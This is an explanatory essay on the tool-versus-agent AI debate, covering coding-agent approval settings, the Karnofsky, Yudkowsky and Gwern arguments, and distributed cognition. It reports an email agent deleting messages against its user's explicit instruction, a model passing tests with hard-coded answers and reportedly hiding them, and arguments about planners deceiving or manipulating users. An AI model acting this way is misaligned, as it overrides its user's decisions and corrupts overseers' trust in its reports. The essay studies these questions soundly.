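# Tool AI, agent AI and the division of cognitive work between people and machines

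## Tools, agents and delegated work

Tool AI works out and displays options or answers, leaving the choice and the action to a person. Agent AI chooses actions and carries them out itself. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, have argued since 2012 over whether very capable AI could remain a tool. A satnav is easy to classify as a tool, but programming work is harder to classify because a person can carry out all the actions while choosing hardly any of them, or the other way round.

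### One repair, handed over in two ways

Suppose an online shop charges 5% sales tax, and a customer complains that an order cost a cent too much. The order has three items, priced at $1.10, $1.30 and $1.30. The shop's program calculates the tax on each item separately and rounds half cents up, so 5.5, 6.5 and 6.5 cents become 6, 7 and 7, for a total of 20 cents. The local tax rules require the tax to be calculated once, on the whole order. 5% of $3.70 is 18.5 cents, which rounds up to 19.

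The developer could take this to a chatbot. She copies the faulty block of code into the chat, describes the complaint and asks for a fix. The chatbot replies with a short explanation and a rewritten block that taxes the order as a whole. She pastes it over the old code without reading it and puts the program back online. The new code uses Python's standard rounding command, which rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, so 18.5 becomes 18 and the shop now collects a cent too little.

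Or she could give the job to a coding agent. She first writes a page of instructions telling it to tax the whole order once, round half cents up, and leave the refund code and stored invoices alone. The page also includes three worked examples that the repaired code must match, one of them a $3.70 order with 19 cents of tax. She then goes to lunch while the agent finds the tax code, rewrites it and runs the three orders. It gets 18 cents instead of 19 for the $3.70 order, so it changes the rounding command and runs the orders again, stopping when all three match.

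Whether the chatbot or the coding agent is the tool depends on the test. If the test is who changed the program, the chatbot is the tool, because it displayed an answer and left the rest to a person, while the coding agent edited files and ran commands with nobody watching. The coding agent is the tool if the test is who decided what customers pay, because a person made that decision for it, whereas the chatbot's answer included the decision.

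| Decision | Chatbot, reply pasted unread | Coding agent, detailed specification |
|---|---|---|
| Tax the order or each item | Chatbot | Developer |
| What to do with half cents | Chatbot, through its choice of command | Developer |
| What counts as fixed | Nobody | Developer |
| Which part of the program to change | Developer | Coding agent |
| What code to write | Chatbot | Coding agent |
| Putting the change into the program | Developer | Coding agent |

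The comparison is skewed because it pairs a careless chatbot user with a careful user of the coding agent. If the chatbot user checked every line and the other just typed "fix the tax" to the coding agent, the usual labels would fit both cases again. But whether they fit would then depend on how each person behaves, which nobody could learn by inspecting the software.

### Chatbots, coding agents and the software around them

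A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In the systems discussed here, its output is text. A chatbot is a language model that replies to messages in a chat window, and the person using it decides what happens next. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task.

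The same model can serve as tool AI or agent AI, depending on the software around it. Anthropic offers its model Claude as a chatbot and also inside Claude Code, a coding agent. In its glossary for Claude Code, Anthropic calls the surrounding software a harness. The harness gives the model access to files, runs the commands the model generates, checks permissions and returns each result to the model. Chat assistants, by contrast, "only respond with text you must apply yourself".

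Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a request to fix failing tests. Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. It uses what it learns at each step to choose the next. The person can interrupt at any point but doesn't have to.

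A prompt is a message from the person to the agent. A turn begins with a prompt and ends when the model finishes responding, however many files it reads or commands it runs in between. A session is the whole conversation, usually about the files in one folder, and the software keeps a transcript of it. The developer who went to lunch had a session of one prompt and one turn.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that a typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and in about 2% of sessions the average exceeded 100. These figures cover only sessions in which a person conversed with the agent. They exclude runs started by another program, which make up a substantial share of use and may have no person present.

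### Deciding, delegating and approving

The same study distinguishes planning decisions from execution decisions. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done, such as deciding to tax the whole order once. Execution decisions are about how to do it, such as which file to change or which command to run. Anthropic had a language model list the meaningful decisions in each session, classify each as planning or execution, and credit it to the person or to Claude.

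Planning and execution sometimes overlap. Choosing a rounding command looks like an execution detail that a developer would gladly ignore, but in the shop it also determined the amount of tax, which is a planning decision. A count of decisions can miss an unstated planning decision if it is part of an execution decision that nobody reads.

Delegation means handing a task to another party together with some of the decisions it requires. The instruction "Fix the tax" hands over nearly all of those decisions, while the developer who wrote the page of instructions kept the planning decisions and handed over the execution. A University of Maryland lecture on coding agents recommends something close to that page, telling students to include a goal, context, constraints and a means of verification in every task prompt. Anthropic also advises users to treat the agent as a capable colleague, who needs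 direction but no list of files to read. People can also delegate to a program that only writes text, as the developer did with the tax rule by pasting the chatbot's reply unread.

Approval is a person's consent to an action the AI has proposed, given before the action runs. The coding agent gets it through a permission request, in which the harness halts, shows the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. For example, if the agent proposes deleting a folder of old test results, the developer sees the command and presses a key to answer. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code halts for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

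Telling an agent to wait is a weaker safeguard than using a harness that makes it wait. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that draws on her own account, reports that it deleted messages anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. A model's working memory is limited, and when a long session fills it, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. That summary seems to have left out Yue's instruction. She had asked the agent to act as tool AI, which would only make suggestions, but the harness still allowed the agent to delete messages without her approval.

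Auto-approve settings let a coding agent act without asking for approval each time. Claude Code's accept-edits mode, for instance, lets the agent change files in the working folder freely but still requires permission for most other commands. Its auto mode goes further and passes actions to a second model, which blocks those it classes as risky and lets the rest run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for most individual and team subscriptions from August 14, and current versions start in auto mode on every plan when opened in a terminal. Some organisations' settings override this, but otherwise a new user who changes nothing will see few permission requests.

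OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable range of approval policies. It can be set to ask before running any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when it needs to go beyond a bounded area, or never to ask. OpenAI also lets users send eligible requests to a reviewer agent, in which case "approval" no longer means a person's consent.

Both products can also run in a mode that comes close to tool AI. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends a read-only mode to people who want to chat or plan without making changes. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but normally does not edit the source code until the person approves the plan. The same model then starts editing in the same session, changing from something like a tool to an agent. Approving the plan means consenting to a set of planning decisions, whereas a person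 who approves a single command mid-task is usually consenting to an execution decision and may have only a vague idea of what the command is for.

### What rides on the distinction

These settings matter more as agents take on longer jobs. By late 2026, coding agents can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure of this ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent typically works several times faster than the human.

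*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's March 2026 time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had too few long tasks that the model could still fail. By May, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours, or two working days, were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's newer results for public models and described their abilities as getting harder to measure.

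Progress has been less even on work that calls for judgment. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is some reason for people to keep making the planning decisions for now, at least where no automatic check can tell a good result from a bad one. The shop's three worked orders were such a check, but the agent could use them only because the developer had already decided the right answers.

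Alignment researchers care about the line between tool and agent because if AI only informs, people can refuse a bad plan before it takes effect. According to LessWrong, a forum long involved in the debate, Holden Karnofsky, who coined the term tool AI, gave the example of Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. Refusing afterwards is sometimes good enough. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer could undo a bad change to the tax code later. But Anthropic notes that these copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases, where a refusal is of little use unless it comes first. The pasted reply is still a problem for the argument, because the developer had every opportunity to refuse it and did not look. A defender of tool AI can answer that an unused veto has value, since the next user may be more careful. How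 much value it has depends on how often people look and whether they would recognise a bad plan if they did.

Distributed cognition offers a way to study this without deciding beforehand who does the thinking. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the theory from studies of ship navigation, and it treats thinking as a process that runs across people, artifacts and time, not only inside one head. An analysis starts by choosing a unit of analysis, the set of people and things it treats as one system. It then follows a particular judgment through that system and notes where it enters, who or what changes it, and where someone could have stopped it. In the shop, the judgment to follow is how to treat half cents. With the chatbot, it entered as a rounding command in the reply and passed through the clipboard into the program, and the developer handled it without changing it. With the coding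 agent, it went from the tax rules to the developer's page and from there into the worked orders. While she was at lunch, the agent compared an 18 with a 19, one of which she had written down that morning.

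## The dispute over tool AI

The argument over tools and agents started with a charity review. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. This small research group, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

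As Karnofsky understood the institute's plan, somebody would write a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, to match human values. The AGI would then do whatever scored highest. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He thought a tool would be safer, since people could examine its plans before acting on them, and he complained that the institute had never explained why AGI couldn't be a tool.

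### Calculate, then report or act

Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick the driver, since nothing in it works towards getting the driver onto a particular road.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would most increase a chosen quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the best action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. The agent instead carries out the best action. Wherever programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can follow it with a summary instead of code that acts. Karnofsky believed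 this was possible in nearly all modern software. Even Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers with their scores so that a person could give the answer. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

The institute's members had discussed a similar idea called oracle AI, which they pictured as an agent locked in a box and allowed only to answer questions. Such an agent might want to get out. Karnofsky's tool would not need to be confined because it would have no wants.

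One objection was that a tool might need to gather data before scoring its options, and gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that the tool would work with the data it had and, if it needed more, explain what to collect and why. He added that people could later skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. Auto-approve settings in coding agents work in much the same way. His safeguard therefore included a way to gradually turn a tool into an agent, and he did not say when to stop.

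### The program he sketched for Tallinn

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published notes of a call together with the emails that followed. In one of them Karnofsky wrote a short program for what he called a Google Maps AGI. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

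```
utility_function = construct_utility_function(user's request)

for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
    score   = utility_function(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far:
        best_action = action

report(best_action)
```

Suppose a driver types "airport by three, no tolls". The first line turns the request into a scoring rule that rewards arriving by three and penalises tolls. For each route, the loop uses `prediction_function` to estimate what would happen, perhaps arrival at 2.40 with a toll or at 2.50 without one, and `utility_function` to score the estimate. The 2.50 route scores higher, and `report` displays it with predictions for different times and conditions that the driver can explore. Replacing `report` with `execute` would turn the system into a self-driving car.

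Karnofsky thought that most of this required only human ability. Only `prediction_function` had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and he imagined it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware. When he asked Tallinn which line worried him, Tallinn chose `prediction_function`. A system powerful enough to predict almost anything might do harm while working out its answer, for instance by seizing computing resources. Tallinn called the function "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and he didn't see why a calculation would interfere with the world.

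Tallinn also worried about a "master" program, a trivial program that asks the predictor for the best action, carries it out and asks again. In his example, the program repeatedly asked what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner connects it, and that doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He worried more about a greedy person using the tool's advice to seize power. Tallinn also predicted that competing groups would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless group to switch on such a system would probably win outright.

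Tallinn was right about the master program. The harness around a coding agent is such a program, and developers found it easy and tempting to connect one to a model. But the harness also issues the permission requests, so the code that turns a model into an agent can make it wait for a person's approval.

Tallinn's probability estimate is less convincing. He gave Karnofsky's scenario a probability below 10% only because it required three things: the first AGI had to be a tool, its predictions had to have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AGI. If the three conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability below about 46% for the product to fall under 10%. If each were 90% likely given the ones before it, the scenario would have a probability of 73%. Tallinn therefore needed to give reasons to doubt the individual conditions.

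### Yudkowsky's four missing parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied to Karnofsky later in 2012. He called four components of the Google Maps AGI magical, meaning that nobody had said how they would work. These components had to work out what the user wanted, model the world, search for a plan and explain the plan to the user.

Karnofsky's loop differs from a real planner most visibly in its search. The loop examines every possible action, which even Google Maps can't do with routes. If the program could send a 20-word message, with 1,000 choices for each word, messages alone would give it 10^60 options to score. A real planner has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on what the user asked for.

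Yudkowsky also doubted that a faster version of human prediction would be enough. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a way to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and they did it with a program that worked quite differently from human intuition. A planner that outdid them would need to do original research and write its own code. This makes Tallinn's rug harder to dismiss as a mere formula, though it doesn't prove that the planner would act outside the computer.

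The first component has turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky's side expected. His colleague Nate Soares gave the example of a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because more water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), a LessWrong discussion, observed that chatbots apply a good deal of common sense to such requests and don't usually take them so literally. Another suggested that they learned this from imitating human writing. Unstated details remain difficult, however. The shop's chatbot understood the complaint but guessed wrongly about half cents, which nobody had mentioned.

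Yudkowsky focused his criticism most on the explanation component. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. Likewise, a planner might propose a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein would cure cancer, but nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted.

The obvious remedy is to require understandable plans. But a program that searches for the most understandable explanation has to predict how the user will react to each candidate, and the user's reaction becomes part of what it is optimising. Yudkowsky went through several possible targets:

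- If the program aims for accurate beliefs, it can choose a forecast that comes true because the user believes it. In one commenter's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, reads that death is certain, and despairs and ends their life. The forecast was accurate and the cure cost nothing.
- If it aims for a good outcome, a false explanation may work better than a true one.
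- If it aims for a happy user, it has a reason to steer the user towards drugs.

The difficulty applies to programs that choose explanations by predicting their effects. Google Maps draws every route by the same fixed rules, and Karnofsky's `report` was also meant to follow fixed rules. The disagreement is therefore over whether a fixed display could make a complicated plan understandable. In the comments, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The program blended 107 algorithms, and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to work out why it made any given prediction. Karnofsky's intuition was that its builders had good displays for showing this, and he said he might look into it.

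People can sometimes check an answer even when they couldn't have followed the reasoning behind it, for example by making the protein and testing it. In mathematics, a program called Lean checks formal proofs line by line. An account that Putera quoted on LessWrong describes a team of AI agents that wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. Lean checked the proof, and a second program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement, so nobody had to trust the agents or read all their work. There is no such checker for a plan to run a company or a country, and trying the plan out may be what the person wanted to avoid.

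Yudkowsky rejected the claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without waiting for a person's approval. Factory robots and trading programs also act by themselves. He argued that people notice the software that communicates with them and overlook the rest.

Towards the end of his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that the choice between a tool and an agent belonged to someone who understood "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He admitted that he had thought at length about what is gained, and how much, when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it exactly. This is a serious gap in both sides' arguments. Karnofsky's argument for safety rested largely on the person who reads the report, but nothing in his program represents that person. It ends at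 `report`, whether someone studies the plan for a week or accepts it unread. Yudkowsky could show that the person's check might fail, but not how much protection it gave when it worked. Later writers have tried to calculate that protection.

### Gwern on speed, chess and traffic

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that people would choose agents over tools because agents are worth more to their owners and learn better.

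The first argument is that customers prefer results to advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route would rather be at the destination without having to drive, and an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice on which stock to buy. Advice is also slower, because a person has to act on it.

Gwern's example is a trading program with a human overseer who accounts for half the delay in each decision. The same arithmetic applies to slower work, such as an hour-long job with 30 minutes of machine work and 30 minutes of human review. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its part shrinks to 3 minutes and the job takes 33, which is only 1.8 times as fast. An instant machine would still leave 30 minutes of review, so the job's speed can at most double. In general, if review takes a share *h* of the original time and the machine becomes *k* times faster, the job speeds up by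 a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*), which can never exceed 1/*h*.

| Machine work | Job with review | Speed-up with review | Job without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.33 | 15 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.82 | 3 minutes |
| 18 seconds | 30.3 minutes | 1.98 | 18 seconds |

Removing the reviewer makes the job twice as fast at first, and about 100 times as fast by the last row. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the machine improves, even if the person is just as useful as before. Running several jobs in parallel doesn't help much, because the reviewer can still check only two an hour.

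The calculation is correct, but it treats the amount of review as fixed. If a person needs only 3 minutes of the original hour, the maximum speedup rises from 2 times to 20. The shop's developer came close to this by settling the tax rule and the worked orders beforehand, then leaving the agent to run them. Speed is also worth far more in trading than in a drug trial that takes years. Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, and mentioned the trading firm Knight Capital. Such firms were fast because they traded without people, but this also made their failures hard to stop, and Knight Capital's losses mounted before people could work out what was wrong and intervene.

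Gwern then argued that a human in the loop can come to reduce quality as well as speed. The evidence comes from advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the programs but still won games by choosing well among the suggested moves. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings for the program to use.

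It is uncertain when chess computers overtook teams of people and computers. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a Chess.com blog post, says that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament because they had a better method of working with the machines, and that computers alone overtook such teams only in the mid-2010s. In *gwern about centaurs*, a LessWrong comment, Gwern wrote that the teams had the advantage for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. On either account, people at first improved the computer's choices and later made them worse. But the rules of chess define winning, whereas the developer had to decide what counted as correct tax. The history shows that human judgment about moves can lose its value, but it leaves open what happens when the person also supplies the goal.

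Gwern's last economic argument used Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, against him. Google Maps gives directions so that people will follow them, and when enough drivers do, they change the traffic. Gwern called the drivers "appendages" of the supposed tool. If each driver takes the route that looks quickest for one car, they can crowd the same streets and all arrive later. The system then receives data about the new traffic and gives new directions. Gwern also suspected that Google constantly tests changes to increase use of the service, and concluded in a footnote that Google Maps may be "a secret agent" with a hidden goal of its own.

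Karnofsky could accept nearly all of this. Any one driver can still turn left when Google Maps recommends turning right. But his description covers one person using one screen, and no single driver's refusal changes the pattern across a city. Whether Google Maps is a tool depends partly on whether we consider one driver or all the drivers in a city.

### Do agents learn better?

Gwern's second argument is that acting helps a system learn. Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and rewarding good results, and Gwern thought this approach could be used almost everywhere. A system could choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on and which experiments to run.

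A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a glue fails, to within about a degree. If it tests random temperatures, it needs roughly 100 tests. If it always tests the midpoint of the range still in doubt, it needs seven, because each result halves the range. In the mathematics Gwern cites, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples or log(1/ε) chosen ones. Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It began by predicting moves from human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

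Gwern also offered a "trivial proof" that an agent can match any tool and sometimes beat it, since the agent can always choose to only give answers. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also compares only performance, whereas Karnofsky preferred tools for safety reasons.

The examples mix two meanings of action. Choosing which part of a sentence to process is an action inside a calculation, and AlphaGo's practice games took place inside a computer. A system trained either way can still display its answer and stop. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that a program could learn chess by trial and error in a simulation, though he doubted that this would work for general intelligence. Gwern's argument is stronger when a system must act in the real world to find the answer. The shop's coding agent learned that its first repair was wrong only by running the $3.70 order and getting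 18 cents. In such work, Karnofsky's first step, calculation, already includes some of his second, action.

### The plan that removes the planner's limits

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that, for almost any goal, a very capable tool's best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. When someone asks a tool how best to reach a goal using their money, energy and influence, the best plans make good use of every resource the person has, including the AI itself.

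The plan could also make the tool an agent less explicitly. It could include copying the software into another system, or turn the tool into an agent as a side effect. It could also get people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong counted as an indirect way of making it an agent. If a shopkeeper asks how to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost, the program might reasonably recommend that it place the orders itself, since the clerk who copies them out every morning adds delay and mistakes.

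Armstrong called this a somewhat weak argument, and it depends on the tool including changes to itself among the plans it evaluates. One commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another proposed telling the tool to suggest a plan and stop, but a reply pointed out that stopping afterwards doesn't change what the plan contains. The person can still refuse, but this plan is unusual because accepting it once gives up the chance to refuse later ones.

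The argument is stronger without the "want" in its title. Automating is often good advice, and a tool that only ranks plans by cost and speed will tend to give it. People may also automate without being advised to. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop humans from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The spread of auto-approve looks more like that gradual process than like the work of a scheming tool.

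### How the forecasts have fared

Karnofsky was among the first to revise his view. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recounts that he had suspected experts ignored the institute because they had the tool idea in mind. He then got to know people in the field and found no AI researchers making the argument. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds two technical reasons: reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and modern methods made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, and current policy proposals such as *Keep The Future Human* reflect the same hope. He now works at Anthropic and discusses the move in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*.

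For several years after he changed his mind, events seemed to support his first view. The popular chatbots of 2022 and 2023 answered questions and left people to act. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to judge the two sides. JP Addison thought "both were fairly wrong". He said a single AI system could do many more things than the tool camp would have predicted, yet was "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had expected such general ability to require agency. Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about where AI was heading. He said he would have been very wrong if, five years later, leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could neither take long series of actions without people nor learn as they went, provided nobody had deliberately held them back.

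The second half of Addison's verdict no longer holds. By late 2026 coding agents carry out long series of actions without a person, which rules out the future that would have proved Kokotajlo wrong. The change came a little later than the companies had advertised. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI predicting in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and attributes the push for agents to demand from users and investors. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought it was premature to call 2025 the "year of the agent" outside coding and that 2026 was a likelier candidate.

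Gwern's economic forecast has therefore been the most accurate, along with Tallinn's remark about waiting for humans. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* had reached the same conclusion in 2012, citing self-driving cars and trading algorithms: "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Karnofsky had expected that anyone who released an AGI as an agent would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of greed. Instead, established companies gradually relaxed their requirements for human approval as they added permissions, automatic checks and ways to undo mistakes.

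Gwern's forecast about learning has a mixed record. Language models gained much of their general ability by predicting text that people had written, without taking any actions. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after this kind of training. This suggests that agency is less necessary for general intelligence than the essay implied, and that a system may be able to act as an agent without being trained to.

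The tool camp's later forecasts were wrong in a different way. In a 2019 book, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI would arrive as many separate services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrated the idea with Google Translate and AlphaGo, two different AIs that nobody had a reason to combine. Developers have since found many reasons to combine abilities, and a single model can now translate, answer medical questions and write code. The software harness around the model determines which of its proposals take effect.

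Karnofsky was partly right. Reporting and acting turned out to be separable, and a company can switch the same model between them with a setting. But he was wrong to expect the report to come with a list of scored options. A language model doesn't normally produce one, and its explanation is more text from the same model.

His confidence that the report would contain no trickery has held up less well. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values without solving the general problem, and If Anyone Builds It quotes users who said it hid the shortcuts in other files. In the shop, this would mean code that returns 19 cents whenever an order comes to $3.70 and gets other orders wrong. The model did this while working as an agent, but a chatbot could display the same code for someone to paste, so leaving out the execution step does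 not make the answer honest. Chatbots also learn partly from human ratings, and Gwern notes that raters easily fall for fluent text that is wrong, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared from optimised explanations.

RobertM, a participant in West's discussion, concluded that the distinction hardly matters for safety. He argued that if an AI can make plans that steer the world better than people can, it makes little difference whether it can also carry them out. That is true if people do whatever the plan recommends, but not if a developer reads the chatbot's rounding command, recognises the mistake and rejects it before any customer pays.

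## How distributed cognition locates a judgment

A developer can reject the chatbot's rounding command only if she notices that it is wrong. That depends partly on what she knows and partly on what else is in front of her, such as the tax rules or a worked order with the correct total. Hutchins based the theory of distributed cognition on a similar finding aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s. No single navigator's abilities explained how well a crew fixed its position, because several navigators produced the result by working with one another and with a set of tools.

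### Where to draw the boundary

*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) gives the theory two principles, one of which concerns the unit of analysis. Psychologists usually draw the boundary around one person, but Hollan and colleagues start from a process, such as fixing a ship's position, and include whatever takes part in it. The boundary therefore depends on functional relations, meaning what each element contributes to the process, rather than on physical closeness. It can include a chart in another room and exclude the navigator's unrelated thoughts.

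The other principle concerns which mechanisms count as cognitive. Traditional cognitive scientists looked for thinking in the symbols that a person manipulates mentally. Hollan and colleagues also include how people handle objects and pass representations to one another. A representation is anything that stands for something else, such as a number on a card, a spoken word or the position of a pointer. They don't count a process as cognitive just because it happens in a brain, or rule one out because it happens among several brains.

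Neither principle sets one correct boundary, because the boundary depends on the process being studied. It is wider for Gwern's city traffic than for Karnofsky's single driver.

Hollan and colleagues list three ways in which a cognitive process can be distributed:

- It can be spread across the members of a group, as when officials write a tax rule and a developer applies it.
- It can combine internal structure, such as the developer's knowledge of her shop, with external structure, such as the worked orders on her page.
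- It can be spread over time, so that the products of earlier events change later ones, as when the coding agent checked its repair against the page the developer had already written.

The main research method is cognitive ethnography, in which researchers learn a trade well enough to follow it and then record in detail what people do. Airline pilots, for example, put the weather radar's test pattern on the screen to remind themselves that a fuel transfer is in progress. Nobody could learn this from the radar's design. Hollan and colleagues also expected automatic records of people's work with computers to become an important source of data. The session transcripts that coding agents now produce are records of this kind.

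### How a cockpit remembers

The best-known worked example is Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, which describes the landing procedure for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. Its wings suit fast flight, so the crew has to enlarge them for landing by extending movable surfaces called slats and flaps. Each setting has a minimum safe speed. Below it, the aircraft comes too close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The crew can't extend everything early, because fast air strains the flaps and slats. The safe speeds also rise with the aircraft's weight, which differs from flight to flight, so pilots can't just memorize one set of speeds.

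One pilot flies the aircraft. The other, here called the monitoring pilot, talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists and operates other systems. With the figures from Hutchins's illustrations, the procedure goes like this:

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do, the monitoring pilot reads the aircraft's weight on the fuel panel. It is 121,600 pounds.
2. The monitoring pilot turns to the 122,000-pound card in a booklet that has a card for every 2,000 pounds. The card lists a minimum of 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128.
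3. The monitoring pilot props the card where both pilots can see it, a few inches below the weight display.
4. The monitoring pilot announces the speeds and slides four markers, called speed bugs, to those positions around the edge of the airspeed dial. The flying pilot repeats the numbers and sets the bugs on a second dial.
5. As the aircraft slows and the needle nears the 227 bug, the flying pilot calls for the slats. The monitoring pilot checks the speed and moves a handle to the label that matches the call. They do the same at the later bugs.
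6. On the final approach, each pilot compares the bugs on both dials with the card and confirms aloud that they agree.
7. At 500 feet, the monitoring pilot calls out something like "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down". This means that the aircraft is four knots faster than intended and descending at 700 feet a minute. The monitoring pilot also calls out the speed whenever it is more than five knots off, starting when the flaps reach their final setting at about 1,000 feet.

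The same few numbers take several forms along the way, and each form suits a different job.

| Form | How long it lasts | What a pilot does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet of cards | The life of the aircraft | Finds the page for the current weight |
| Card on display | This approach | Reads the speeds and checks the weight |
| Spoken speeds | A moment | Hears them and repeats them |
| Speed bugs | This approach | Sees how close the needle is |
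| Call at 500 feet | A moment | Hears how far off the speed is |

Hutchins concluded that the cockpit itself remembers the speeds. He counted a system as remembering if it creates a representation, saves it and later uses it to organise what happens next. The pilots still rely on their own memories to hold each number in mind while setting a bug and to know which flap setting goes with which bug. But neither pilot has to recall the number 227 when the aircraft begins to slow down, ten to fifteen minutes later. A complete theory of individual memory would therefore leave much of the landing unexplained.

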